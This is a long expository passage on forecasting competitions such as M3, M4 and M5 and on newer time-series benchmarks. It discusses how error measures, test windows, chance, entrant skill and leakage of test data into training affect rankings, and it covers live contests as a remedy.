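In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether M5's data represent other retailers. They compared the Walmart series with 7,248 series covering two years from a Greek supermarket chain and 174,654 covering more than four years from the Ecuadorian retailer Favorita. They calculated 836 features from each of daily, weekly and monthly sales, then reduced these 2,508 features to the 42 most informative. They mapped the series using those features, divided the map into 900 squares and counted the series in squares that contained no Walmart series. Only 0.37% of the Greek series and 2.48% of the Ecuadorian ones were in such squares, so Theodorou and colleagues concluded that M5's findings can be relevant to various retailers.

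That conclusion depends on counting a square as covered if it holds even one Walmart series, as they acknowledge. The three retailers have quite different mixtures of series. In their classification, 73% of the Walmart series are intermittent, with frequent days of no sales but fairly steady amounts otherwise, against 30% of the Greek series and 25% of the Ecuadorian ones. A contest ranks methods by their average error, which depends on the mixture. Suppose two methods have these errors relative to a benchmark:

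| | Intermittent series | Other series | Average, 73% intermittent | Average, 25% intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Method B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Method A wins with Walmart's mixture of series and loses clearly with Favorita's, although the errors on each type of series are the same in both cases. These figures are invented, but any retailer that reads only the final ranking has this problem. With a published breakdown of errors by type of series, the retailer could calculate an average for its own mixture.

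*QuitoBench* (2026) compares 1,290 items from one organisation with 11 public datasets by measuring how much their distributions of trend, seasonality and predictability overlap. A public collection with the right kinds of series in the wrong proportions would score badly on this measure.

The map of the three retailers also uses only sales data. Walmart keeps its prices constantly low, while the Greek chain and Favorita rely on promotions and discounts. Two series can have similar features even though a promotion calendar would help forecast only one of them. Theodorou and colleagues add that online shops, pharmacies and technology retailers may have different patterns from the grocers they studied.

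Even with a complete description of the mixture, a forecaster might not know which method to use for a particular series. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), researchers tested this with simulated series and 1,000 monthly series from M4. The simulated series covered 76% to 89% of M4's region of the map, depending on the settings. For each M4 series, the researchers used the ten nearest simulated series to predict how Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. The predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results and were no better than making the same prediction for every series.

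This test covers one pair of methods, and real series may have features that simulated ones lack. TimesFM-3 may also have been trained on the M4 data, which would give it an advantage unrelated to the features. Still, the result is a serious problem for choosing a method by finding the nearest point on a map, because the usual features describe a series' past, and two series with similar pasts can develop differently.

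### Newer public benchmarks

GIFT-Eval is one of the best-known large public benchmarks for comparing pretrained forecasting models. Its main test portion has 144,000 series from seven domains, which differ greatly in how strongly their series trend. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), average trend strength is 0.90 for the economic and financial series and 0.47 for the transport series, which are also the hardest to predict.

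Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, argue that such benchmarks mostly reuse old datasets and set tasks that nobody needs. For example, a benchmark may require forecasts 720 steps ahead for every dataset, whether a step is an hour or a week. Their own benchmark, TIME, has 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They chose each horizon to suit how the forecasts would be used, with help from experts and a language model, and made each test period long enough to cover complete seasonal cycles.

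TIME is closer to real tasks in these respects, but Qiao and colleagues removed series that a statistical test could not distinguish from noise, and replaced extreme values that they took for errors. Firms have to forecast their erratic products too. TIME also supplies no additional information such as prices. *fev-bench* (2025) includes such information in some of its 100 tasks, and scores forecasts made from up to 20 dates for the smaller datasets.

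Rankings on these broad benchmarks agree fairly well. A pretrained model tested in *t0* (2026) came 11th of 17 on GIFT-Eval, 12th of 20 on fev-bench and 8th of 12 on TIME, just below the middle each time. The TIME result is the most informative because its data are mostly new. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided the series into eight groups by structure, and TimesFM 3.0 came first in at least five groups on every set of tasks. But its advantage over the seasonal naive forecast varied. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, its error was 49% lower in one group and 30% lower in another. In Fildes's retail example, too, the methods kept their order while the margins between them changed.

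However, a firm has one source of data, and an average over dozens of sources can hide cases where the ranking of models changes. *IND-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark of 187 tasks from nine public datasets relevant to industry. The tasks in its core datasets forecast between five minutes and two days ahead, while most GIFT-Eval tasks forecast more than a day ahead. *IND-Eval* found that the ranking of models reversed between some of the datasets, and it recommends choosing a model based on its intended use rather than its overall rank. This is more direct evidence for Fildes and Kolassa's view than the broad benchmarks provide against it.

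### Running an internal contest

A firm that runs its own contest avoids Thompson's objection, because it knows which population it cares about. A grocer with 20,000 products can draw 500 at random and apply the results to the rest. It should keep products that are hard to forecast in the draw, including those that rarely sell.

The decision a forecast supports determines its horizon. Kolassa's retailers needed daily forecasts to restock shelves, monthly ones for warehouse orders and quarterly ones for negotiating contracts. A method that suits one may not suit the others, so each type of forecast needs its own test.

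The shortlist should include the naive and seasonal naive forecasts and the firm's current method, since the firm needs to know whether changing is worthwhile. The other candidates can come from published contests. For a grocer these might be a simple combination of statistical forecasts, which did well in M4, and a LightGBM model trained on all the products, as in M5. Given Kolassa's warning, the grocer should ignore the error percentages these methods achieved elsewhere.

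The grocer then tests the methods on its own past data, forecasting from many dates. A test period of 364 days covers every season and, with a horizon of 14 days, gives 364 ÷ 14 = 26 windows that do not overlap. Testing five methods on 500 products would need 65,000 forecasts, a modest job for a computer. At each date, a method may use only what the grocer knew then, which includes promotions it had already planned but not the weather that followed.

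Bojer and Meldgaard found that successful Kaggle entrants checked their models on a held-out period as long as the forecast horizon. The grocer can use the year of tests to adjust the methods and choose among them, and keep a later period untouched for a final check. If the chosen method does much worse in that later period, the grocer has probably fitted it too closely to the test year.

The error measure should reflect what mistakes cost the firm. If the grocer orders too many strawberries, it has to throw some away, but extra cans only tie up money and shelf space. MAPE penalizes a 10% overestimate and a 10% underestimate equally. The grocer could instead add up the cost of leftover units and lost sales, using different figures for fresh and canned goods. It should also mark the days when a product sold out, since sales on those days understate demand.

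Many systems overwrite past forecasts, so firms often lack them when they want to compare a new method with their old one. Kolassa therefore advised firms to store every forecast along with the sales, so that they can later check how good the forecasts made in a given month were and whether a change of method improved them.

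## Whether a ranking measures the method

The ranking in a forecasting contest depends partly on the methods, but also on the error measure, the weeks the organiser happened to test, chance, and the people who applied the methods. This is true whether a firm runs the contest on its own products or Makridakis runs it on 100,000 series.

### The error measure

In the 1982 M competition, Bayesian forecasting had the lowest squared error, both on all 1,001 series and on the sample of 111. Everette Gardner, in Armstrong and Lusk's 1983 commentary, called it mediocre on the other measures. The ranking of the combined forecast that Makridakis recommended, an average of six simple methods, also depended on the error measure. The combination beat its components on MAPE and on average rank, but Holt's method did about as well on the median percentage error. Three of the six components beat the combination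 on squared error, because two others were so poor on that measure that they made the combined forecast worse.

Gardner thought squared error mattered because large errors do the most damage. A factory cannot add capacity in a month, and a manager on a fixed budget cannot absorb a large forecast error. However, the organisers had averaged squared errors over series with very different levels, so the series with the largest numbers dominated the average. The Bayesian entry's first place may therefore reflect its accuracy on only a small part of the collection.

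Two methods can swap places in a ranking even on a single series. Suppose a product sells nothing on six days out of ten and five units on each of the other four. Method A forecasts zero every day, and method B forecasts the average of two units.

| | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Method A (always 0) | (6 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ 10 = 2.0 | (6 × 0 + 4 × 25) ÷ 10 = 10.0 |
| Method B (always 2) | (6 × 2 + 4 × 3) ÷ 10 = 2.4 | (6 × 4 + 4 × 9) ÷ 10 = 6.0 |

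Method A scores better on absolute error, but a shop that followed it would never stock the product. Many Walmart products sell nothing on most days, so the M5 organisers chose a squared measure to avoid this problem. The measure, root mean squared scaled error, is the squared counterpart of MASE.

The mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error, so neither method is wrong here. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that the mean and median are the same only when the distribution is symmetric.

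MAPE favours an even lower forecast. Suppose sales will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 misses by 100% in one case and 33% in the other, an average of 67%. A forecast of 50 is exactly right in one case and misses by 67% in the other, an average of 33%, which is the lowest any forecast can achieve here. When neither sales nor forecasts can be negative, a forecast that is too low misses by at most 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any percentage.

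sMAPE was meant to cure this lopsidedness, but it is lopsided in another way. If actual sales are 100, a forecast of 50 scores 66.7% and a forecast of 150 scores 40%, although both miss by 50. If actual sales are zero, every forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 1,000. Hewamalage and colleagues still regularly find papers at leading machine-learning conferences that use MAPE on data for which it is clearly unsuitable, because their authors take it for a general-purpose measure.

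M4 combined sMAPE with MASE, which Fildes found one of the less satisfactory parts of the contest. He referred readers to a commentary by Paul Goodwin. According to Makridakis and colleagues, Hyndman objected that a score should correspond to a well-recognised feature of the forecast distribution. MASE corresponds to the median, but an average of MASE and sMAPE does not correspond to anything so simple, so an entrant cannot easily say which feature of the distribution the winning forecasts estimated.

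Hyndman was more critical of how M4 scored prediction intervals. The Winkler score of a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The score is in the units of the data, so the organisers used a scaled version, which Hyndman considered ad hoc, with unknown properties. Before the contest, Hyndman had asked for full forecast distributions instead of intervals, such as the 99 percentiles that GEFCom 2014 collected.

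### What the average covers

An organiser must also decide how much each series counts. In M4 every series counted equally, so the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, 95% of the collection, largely determined the overall ranking. *Forecasting with high frequency data* (Hong, 2020) reports that the teams' ranking differed notably between frequencies. The 414 hourly series contributed less than half a percent of the total weight, so the overall ranking is of little use to a firm that forecasts hourly demand.

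M5 went further and weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars. It grouped the series into twelve levels of detail, each of which counted equally toward the score. Series for one product in one store make up 71% of the total but only a twelfth of the score. Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the top 50 teams on each series separately and averaged the ranks, which gives every series equal weight. By average rank, the winner came 13th, and the teams that had placed second to fifth came 47th, 6th, 17th and 29th. Nine of the 50 teams, including the runner-up, had a worse average rank than the exponential smoothing benchmark. In M4, the five most accurate entries were also the top five by average rank.

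Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, compared the entries with the benchmark on each series. The winner was more accurate than the benchmark on 58.5% of the series, and the runner-up on only 6.7%. Kolassa attributes the runner-up's low figure to its use of whole numbers. If a product sells one unit every three days, the best daily forecast under squared error is 0.33, and rounding it to zero makes it worse. The benchmark beat all five prize-winning entries on 19.3% of the series.

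M5's weights were reasonable for a retailer that cares most about revenue. With those weights, the competition identified the best methods for forecasting the sales totals of ten Walmart stores, which may not be the best methods for other retail data.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* leaves out average ranks because they depend on how many methods are in the comparison and hide the size of the errors. Suppose only A and B are compared, and A beats B on two series out of three. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If two more methods are added that finish behind both on the first two series but between them on the third, where B leads, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now ranks ahead of A although neither method's forecasts have changed.

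Researchers disagree about how often the choice of measure matters in practice. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, found significant agreement among the measures used in M3. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which the rankings from different measures differed only slightly, particularly when the measures were of the same kind. Armstrong replied to Koning and colleagues that his work with Collopy had shown that the most accurate method varied substantially with the measure, especially when there were few series.

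These findings are compatible. Over a large collection, a good method tends to do well on most sensible measures, so the rankings broadly agree. But the top methods have similar scores, so a small disagreement between measures can change the winner. In M3, Theta had the lowest sMAPE, but the commercial program ForecastX had a slightly lower MAPE. In M5, the disagreement was large because the data contained many zeros and the weights were very uneven.

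Even a suitable accuracy measure may not reflect how useful a forecast is. Kolassa gives the example of a product that sells three units in a week. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the shop can order only in cartons of eight and has none in stock, it orders one carton either way. Of 929 products at a European retailer he worked with, only 168 could be ordered singly, and the most common carton held twelve.

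### One test period

The M5 organisers scored the final forecasts on a single 28-day window, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, and later called the use of only one window a drawback. They had picked the period at random, subject to conditions such as including at least two special events. It contained Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals.

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, measured how much it mattered by testing several methods on five successive 28-day windows, the last of which decided M5. Two of their models used LightGBM, the program most of the leading entries used, to forecast every product in every store, with inputs taken from the winning entry. The recursive model forecasts one day ahead, then uses that forecast as an input for the next day. The direct model leaves out the most recent sales and can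 forecast all 28 days at once. A third LightGBM model forecasts each department's total in each store and divides it among the products according to their recent shares. Ma and Fildes also ran the winner's code, which averages six models. The table shows the M5 scores, where lower is better.

| Window starting | 1 Feb | 29 Feb | 28 Mar | 25 Apr | 23 May (M5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
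| Recursive model | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Direct model | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| Winner's combination | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |
| Department model | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.563 |

The direct model scored 0.510 in the deciding window, better than the 0.520 with which YeonJun Im won the contest. In the window four weeks earlier, it was last of the four, and the recursive model was first by a wide margin. The department model beat the winner's combination in every window except the deciding one. Ma and Fildes called the final M5 ranking "somewhat of a lottery". One team used a variant of the direct model, had seen it do poorly in earlier windows, and was surprised to finish fourth.

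The order was much steadier for single products in single stores, where the recursive model came first in four of the five windows and was only 0.001 behind the winner's combination in the last. The instability came from the totals, and the reason is that errors on different products can be related. If $n$ products each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in their total is

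$$n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

If the forecast errors for 1,000 products each have $\sigma = 1$ and are uncorrelated, the error in their total has a variance of 1,000. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of errors raises it to 10,990, about eleven times as much. A model trained to forecast single products does not account for these correlations, which change from month to month as weather or other shocks move many products together. The M5 competition scored forecasts at twelve levels, eleven of which were totals of some kind.

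Some of the M5 findings held up in the check. Ma and Fildes also fitted a separate regression to every product in every store, and the winner's combination beat it in all five windows. The advantage of cross-learning over that benchmark was therefore not specific to June 2016, although the order of the leading teams may have been. The windows all fall between February and June of one year, so they don't cover Christmas.

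A rolling origin reduces the risk by averaging over several windows, so that one unusual month counts for less. If the luck in each window were independent, averaging over $k$ windows would divide it by $\sqrt{k}$, so twelve windows would cut it to about 29% of its single-window size. But more entrants drop out, because they often have to adjust their models in every round. Makridakis and colleagues add that a rolling contest also shuts out people who missed the early rounds or cannot commit themselves for months. A ranking of the entrants who finish therefore partly measures their ability to keep taking part.

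Organisers who run the entrants' code themselves avoid the dropouts but must supply the computing. The slower of the two best M4 entries, which took 32 days for one origin, would need 384 days of machine time for twelve origins, or about a month on twelve machines. Pretrained models take less computing to test this way because they need no refitting. Recent benchmarks for them, such as *fev-bench* and TIME, have moved toward more forecast dates or longer test periods.

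### Chance and significance tests

The original M3 report used no formal significance tests, and Koning and colleagues added them in 2005. Their technique, multiple comparisons with the best, ranks all the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks, and puts an interval around each average. If two methods' intervals do not overlap, the methods differ significantly. They found that some M3 methods were significantly better than others, and confirmed that complexity was unrelated to accuracy. But they judged that M3 had not proven that a combination is better than the methods it combines.

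Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, argued that this last conclusion rested on the wrong comparison. Koning and colleagues had tested whether the combination beat all its components, including the best. A forecaster rarely knows in advance which component will be best, so the useful comparison is with a typical component. In M3, the combination's error was 4.7% lower than the typical component's. The combination also beat the typical component in all 30 earlier studies that Armstrong had collected, by 3.4% to 24.2%, with an average of 12.5%.

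He went on to argue that researchers should stop reporting significance tests and instead report effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications. In one 2005 issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, he found that 11 of the 12 papers used significance tests, including one of his own.

Armstrong was right about combining forecasts, where 30 studies that agree are better evidence than a test on one contest. His ban on significance tests is harder to defend, because a confidence interval rests on the same calculation and assumptions as a test. His call for replications matters more for competitions, because a test based on many series from one period cannot show whether the ranking would hold in another. Ma and Fildes's results show that it may not.

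The test also uses a different measure from M5, which awarded its prizes on a weighted average. *Accuracy of forecasting methods*, a guide to the technique, points out that comparing average ranks amounts to comparing the methods' median errors. When Makridakis and colleagues applied the test to the top 50 teams, those in 8th, 10th and 11th place were significantly better than most of the others, and only one of the five prize-winners did equally well.

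The organisers' main answer to the charge that winners were lucky is that nobody could win by random choices on 100,000 series. Hyndman expected any difference in accuracy to be statistically significant with so many series. A rough calculation supports him. If the gap between two methods' MASE has a standard deviation of 0.5 across series, the standard error of the average gap is 0.5 ÷ √100,000, or about 0.0016, so an average gap of just over 0.003 is significant. If MASE is around 1, that is a difference of 0.3%, which no firm would notice. Statistical significance at this scale is therefore a poor guide to whether a difference is worth having, as Armstrong argued.

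The calculation also assumes that the series are independent. All 42,840 series in M5 covered the same 28 days in the same ten stores, and many were totals of the others, so they contained much less evidence than 42,840 independent series would. Even when a calculation rules out random choices, luck can still affect the order of good entries. The teams in third, fourth and fifth place in M5 all scored 0.536 to three decimal places, and the winner beat the runner-up by 1.5%. In Ma and Fildes's test, the score of the winner's own combination ranged from 0.518 to 0.634, depending on the month. Luck is unlikely to explain the 22.4% by which the winner beat the benchmark, but it could plausibly explain the order among the leaders.

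### The entrant

Most of the code that M5 participants published used LightGBM, as did most of the leading entries that the organisers could examine. Yet 92.5% of the teams scored worse than exponential smoothing. If the choice of program had decided the ranking, LightGBM users would have finished close together. How teams chose inputs, grouped products and checked their models before submitting must have mattered a great deal.

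Teams also differed in effort. Most submitted only once, and Kolassa allows that many may have lost interest after a first attempt. He argues that even this shows beating exponential smoothing takes more than putting together a standard machine-learning program. He provocatively concludes that a newcomer has a 7.5% chance of beating the benchmark. That figure covers everyone who entered, including people who made little effort, so it is too pessimistic for a firm that hires a competent analyst.

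Im, the winner, was an undergraduate with little knowledge of forecasting and no experience in forecasting sales, but he was careful about the problem that the single test window created. He tested his models on four successive 28-day windows and looked at how much their errors varied as well as at the average. Makridakis and colleagues drew a different lesson from his win, suggesting that knowledge and experience may become less important as machine learning spreads.

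In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (2022), Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues noted that every M competition has had a different winner, and asked whether a method can win more than once. They emailed a survey to 73 experts who had contributed to a large review of forecasting, and 17 replied. They also interviewed seven leading forecasters, including past editors of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, for about 20 minutes each.

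When asked why the winner keeps changing, 44% of those who answered pointed to the dataset, 25% to statistical methods, 19% to random or other elements, and only 6% to improvements in the methods. In the interviews, one expert said that the third or fourth M5 team might have won if "you toss the dice differently". Another regarded first place in M5 as no better than fifth or tenth.

The survey is weak evidence. The percentages fit 16 answers, so the 44% is seven people and the 6% is one. Fewer than a quarter of the experts replied, and those who did may have had stronger views about M5 than the rest. Alroomi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. More importantly, the survey collected opinions about why methods win, which cannot separate the effects of data, skill and luck.

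The change in winners from one contest to the next also doesn't show whether a ranking measures the method. There have been only a few contests, each with different data, and new methods appeared between them. The best available method could still lose to one of several thousand entries that happened to suit the test period. Some programs and approaches do recur near the top. LightGBM had won contests on Kaggle before M5, and one of the interviewed experts noted that the approach that came fourth in M4 finished 47th in M5. That put it in the top 1% of the 5,507 teams.

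### Repairs and their costs

The ranking's dependence on the error measure is the easiest problem for organisers to fix. If they publish the forecasts, anyone can recompute the ranking with another measure. The recomputed ranking is not quite fair, because entrants aim at the announced measure, and a forecast of the mean will look poor when judged as a forecast of the median. Asking for the whole distribution avoids this, since the organiser can derive the mean, the median or any other summary from it, but it makes entries much larger. M5's separate contest on uncertainty asked for nine quantiles for each of 42,840 series on each of 28 days, or about 10.8 million numbers per entry, compared with about 850,000 in the accuracy contest.

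Organisers can deal with luck among the leading entries through better reporting rather than more data. They can publish each entry's score in every window and name a leading group whose order is uncertain. Prizes make this difficult because the money has to go to someone. M5 paid $25,000 for first place and $2,000 for fifth, and the evidence for their order does not justify that gap.

Computing time is hard to compare fairly. Makridakis and colleagues want organisers to weigh any gain in accuracy against the extra computing it requires, but they admit that running time depends partly on how well the entrant programs. An entry may be slow because its method needs a lot of computing or because its code is inefficient.

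The entrant's skill is the hardest influence to remove from a ranking. Running the winner's code on new data, as Ma and Fildes did, shows how the code performs without its author's last-minute choices, but the code's design still reflects its author's skill. Assigning methods to teams at random would separate skill from method better, but testing ten methods with five teams each would require 50 competent teams, most of them running a method they had not chosen. Chatfield's 1979 complaint about unskilled use of a method would then apply to almost every entry.

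## How test answers leak, and what live contests fix

An entry can also rank higher because the participant or the model had information about the test answers before forecasting. Forecasters call this leakage, and it rarely involves cheating. The M4 organisers accidentally revealed some answers, researchers tune new methods to old contest data whose answers are public, and developers train large models on the archives that supply the tests.

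### Copied values in M4's daily data

A team of 24 students and their instructor at the University of Tartu beat M4's main benchmark on the daily series with a program that mostly copied values from elsewhere in the data. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) describe the program, called the correlator, in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*. It took the last 14 published days of a series and searched the whole daily collection for another 14-day stretch whose correlation with those days was at least 0.9999. If it found one, it rescaled the 14 days that followed and used them as the forecast. With three days instead of 14, for example, if one series ends with 10, 12 and 11 and another contains 100, 120 and 110 followed by 130, the correlator forecasts 13.

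Unrelated series should almost never match so closely, but the correlator found a match for 518 of the 4,227 daily series. On those series its error was about a tenth of the naive forecast's. For the rest, the team used the median of five ordinary forecasts. These are the scores over all the daily series, on M4's combined measure OWA (1 equals the naive forecast, and lower is better):

| Forecast | OWA |
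|---|---|
| Median of five ordinary methods, no correlator | 0.995 |
| Comb, the main M4 benchmark | 0.979 |
| With the correlator, as submitted (two bugs) | 0.930 |
| With the correlator, restricted to past values | 0.917 |
| With the correlator, bugs corrected | 0.903 |

M4's series ended on different dates, so the published part of one series could cover the two weeks hidden in a related one. The organisers released the starting dates after the contest, and Ingel and colleagues then found that the correlator had used future values in 26% of its matches. When restricted to past values, it still kept about 85% of its gain over the ordinary methods.

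They attribute the remaining gain to faults in the data. The ends of 1,004 daily series matched another stretch of data almost perfectly, in some cases for thousands of days. Twelve of these series repeated themselves, and one series was another cut into three pieces and rearranged. Some of the starting dates also look wrong, which makes the 26% uncertain. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes called the integrity of the daily data questionable. Daily series were only 4% of M4, so the leak can't have affected the overall ranking much, but it weakens any conclusion about daily forecasting.

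The organisers had withheld the dates so that entrants could not look up the actual values. Ingel and colleagues asked future organisers to publish them, because with dates they could have excluded every match that lay in the future. But dates also help a dishonest entrant to exploit leakage. An organiser can avoid this problem by ending the published part of every series on the same day, as in M5, because then no published value is later than a hidden one. This leaves out some recent data from the series that run longest.

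### Tuning methods to old contests

Once a contest's answers are public, a researcher can distort a comparison without copying any of them. Suppose a researcher tests 100 equally accurate versions of a method against those answers, and chance shifts each version's measured error by a standard deviation of 0.5%. On average, the version that scores best will look about 1.25% better than it is, and the researcher will publish that one.

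Researchers had been testing new methods on the M3 data for 17 years when Hyndman called the data "done to death". Nobody seems to have measured how much this repeated testing inflated the scores.

The same doubt applies to comparisons with M4 entries. N-BEATS beat Smyl's winning entry, but its developers, unlike Smyl, could see the test answers. They may not have used the answers, but a blind contest would have made it impossible. The M5 runner-up used N-BEATS on new data, which is better evidence of the method's quality.

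Researchers can also choose which public datasets to report. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) cites a study in which 46% of the models tested could be made to look like the best available by picking four favourable datasets.

New contests reduce this advantage, as Hyndman has argued, because they supply data that nobody has tuned a method to. But contests can be far apart, as with the 18 years between M3 and M4.

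### Pretrained forecasting models

A test of a pretrained model, such as Chronos or TimesFM, is fair only if the test series are new to the model. Meyer and colleagues identified 401 datasets used by 22 such models. Only 6% of them, about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was also used to test Chronos and TimesFM.

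Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because the same data can appear under different names or in different forms. One electricity dataset goes by three names. Chronos's training data includes solar power data from every US state, and the benchmark GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama data, taken from a different repository and averaged over longer intervals.

GIFT-Eval's creators measured the effect by retraining a model called Moirai without their test data and comparing it with the original, which had seen some of it. Here are the average percentage errors for Seattle road traffic, recorded every five minutes, at a medium horizon:

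| Size of Moirai | Original, with leakage | Retrained, without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 77% |
| Base | 42% | 83% |
| Large | 33% | 85% |

Leakage appears to have cut the large model's error by more than half but barely helped the small one. The two versions were trained on different collections, though, so other differences between the collections may explain part of the gap.

A model can also learn about a test period from other series that cover the same dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on Madrid's public transport in which researchers withheld all metro data from training. A model trained on bus, road and train traffic from the test period had an average error of 248 on the metro, against 439 for a model whose training data stopped before that period. Meyer and colleagues then ran their own test on the American S&P 500 share index during the crash of 2020.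 Training a small model on seven other share indices up to the end of 2020, instead of 2019, lowered its error up to 1 May by 12%, although these were only seven of its 484 training series. After that date the two versions were equally accurate.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from rain gauges. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found exact copies of daily rainfall records from one group of American gauges in Chronos's training files. They compared Chronos's forecasts for those gauges with its forecasts, over the same years, for nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos did slightly worse on the records it had trained on, which were harder to forecast. After adjusting for that difficulty, they found the data consistent with an advantage from training on the records of at most 5% to 6% of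 Chronos's error.

Yang and colleagues then planted copies of series in a training collection and continued training six models on it. The models that learned the copies had to be trained on each one between 8 and 80 times before they forecast it noticeably better. Chronos's original training had included each day of the rainfall records only about once. The small Moirai learned nothing detectable after 320 exposures, which fits its tiny gain in the Seattle figures. The researchers did not test the large Moirai, which seemed to gain most, because they could not train it stably.

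The effect of leakage therefore seems to depend on the model's size, how often it saw the data and how easy the data are to memorise. Rainfall is probably hard to memorise, since about 73% of the days were dry. An organiser who lacks this information about each entry cannot correct the scores afterwards.

### Language models and past questions

Researchers often test language models on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new answers takes months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing only on resolved questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher collects resolved questions from 2021, including whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found this fault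 in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. They advise keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Search tools cause another leak. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected what became important later. Training cutoffs, the dates when models' training data is supposed to end, are also unreliable, so a model's release date is a safer limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. Earlier news may have been enough to guess the date, however.

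Even a little leaked information can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If the pull covers a fraction $w$ of the distance, then

$$\text{Brier with leakage} = (1-w)^2 \times \text{honest Brier}$$

Suppose a model with no leaked information would give 60% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If traces of the news in its training data raise the forecast to 80%, halfway to certainty, the score falls to 0.04. That is three-quarters of the improvement that a forecast of 100% would bring.

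Many researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison with five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. A model knows more about the period just before its cutoff, and that knowledge goes out of date, so this kind of comparison can suggest leakage where there is none.

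They propose two better tests. The first looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the model's training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers end at the cutoff. The second compares the model with one whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions. With these tests they found one case of leakage concentrated at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged. The first test can miss leakage about older events, because reports of an outcome take time to enter the training data.

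### Testing on data that do not exist yet

Meyer and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers, not model developers, should prevent leakage. They propose letting developers train on anything and testing models only on data recorded after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This also stops models from learning about the test period through related series.

Several newer benchmarks follow similar rules. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing each model only on data from after its knowledge cutoff. It argues against relying on datasets that no model is known to have trained on, because many developers do not publish their training data, few unused datasets remain, and future models may train on them. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes a benchmark that continually collects new public data and scores each model only on tasks issued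 after it joined. In *TS-Arena* (2025), models must register their forecasts before the outcomes exist. By the end of 2025, it had run more than 5,000 rounds on 186 energy series.

*LiveHouse-TS* and *TS-Arena* describe live competitions, like M2, GEFCom 2017 and the Wikipedia contest on Kaggle. Makridakis and colleagues point out that entrants in such contests can use any current information, as forecasters do at work.

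The main drawback of live contests is delay. M4 asked for yearly forecasts six years ahead, so a live M4 would have taken about six years to score. Even with short-term questions, ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, lists a new system on its main ranking only after 50 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a preliminary ranking that takes about ten days, but that ranking relies on one type of question and on whichever questions resolve quickly.

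Organisers also have to collect data and update scores as outcomes arrive, and participants who must return for every round often drop out. Because outcomes arrive slowly, a live contest usually has fewer of them than a contest on past data, so chance has a larger effect on the results.

A live contest also doesn't stop entrants from copying other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a model can read the current odds on a prediction market, matching the market's accuracy isn't evidence of skill. Beating the market is better evidence of skill.

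### Tourism during and after the pandemic

During the pandemic, past data were almost useless for forecasting tourism. In July 2020 the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* announced a contest in which three teams forecast visitor numbers for 20 countries and regions. They first forecast 2019, for which the figures already existed. The Asia and Pacific team did best by combining five time series models, with an error 22% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. A contest on past data would have ended there, after testing the methods only on a normal year. The teams then had to forecast 2020 and 2021. Li and Ruan (2026) report in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* that two teams adjusted their statistical forecasts by judgement. One considered border policies and vaccine development, and the other drew up three scenarios.

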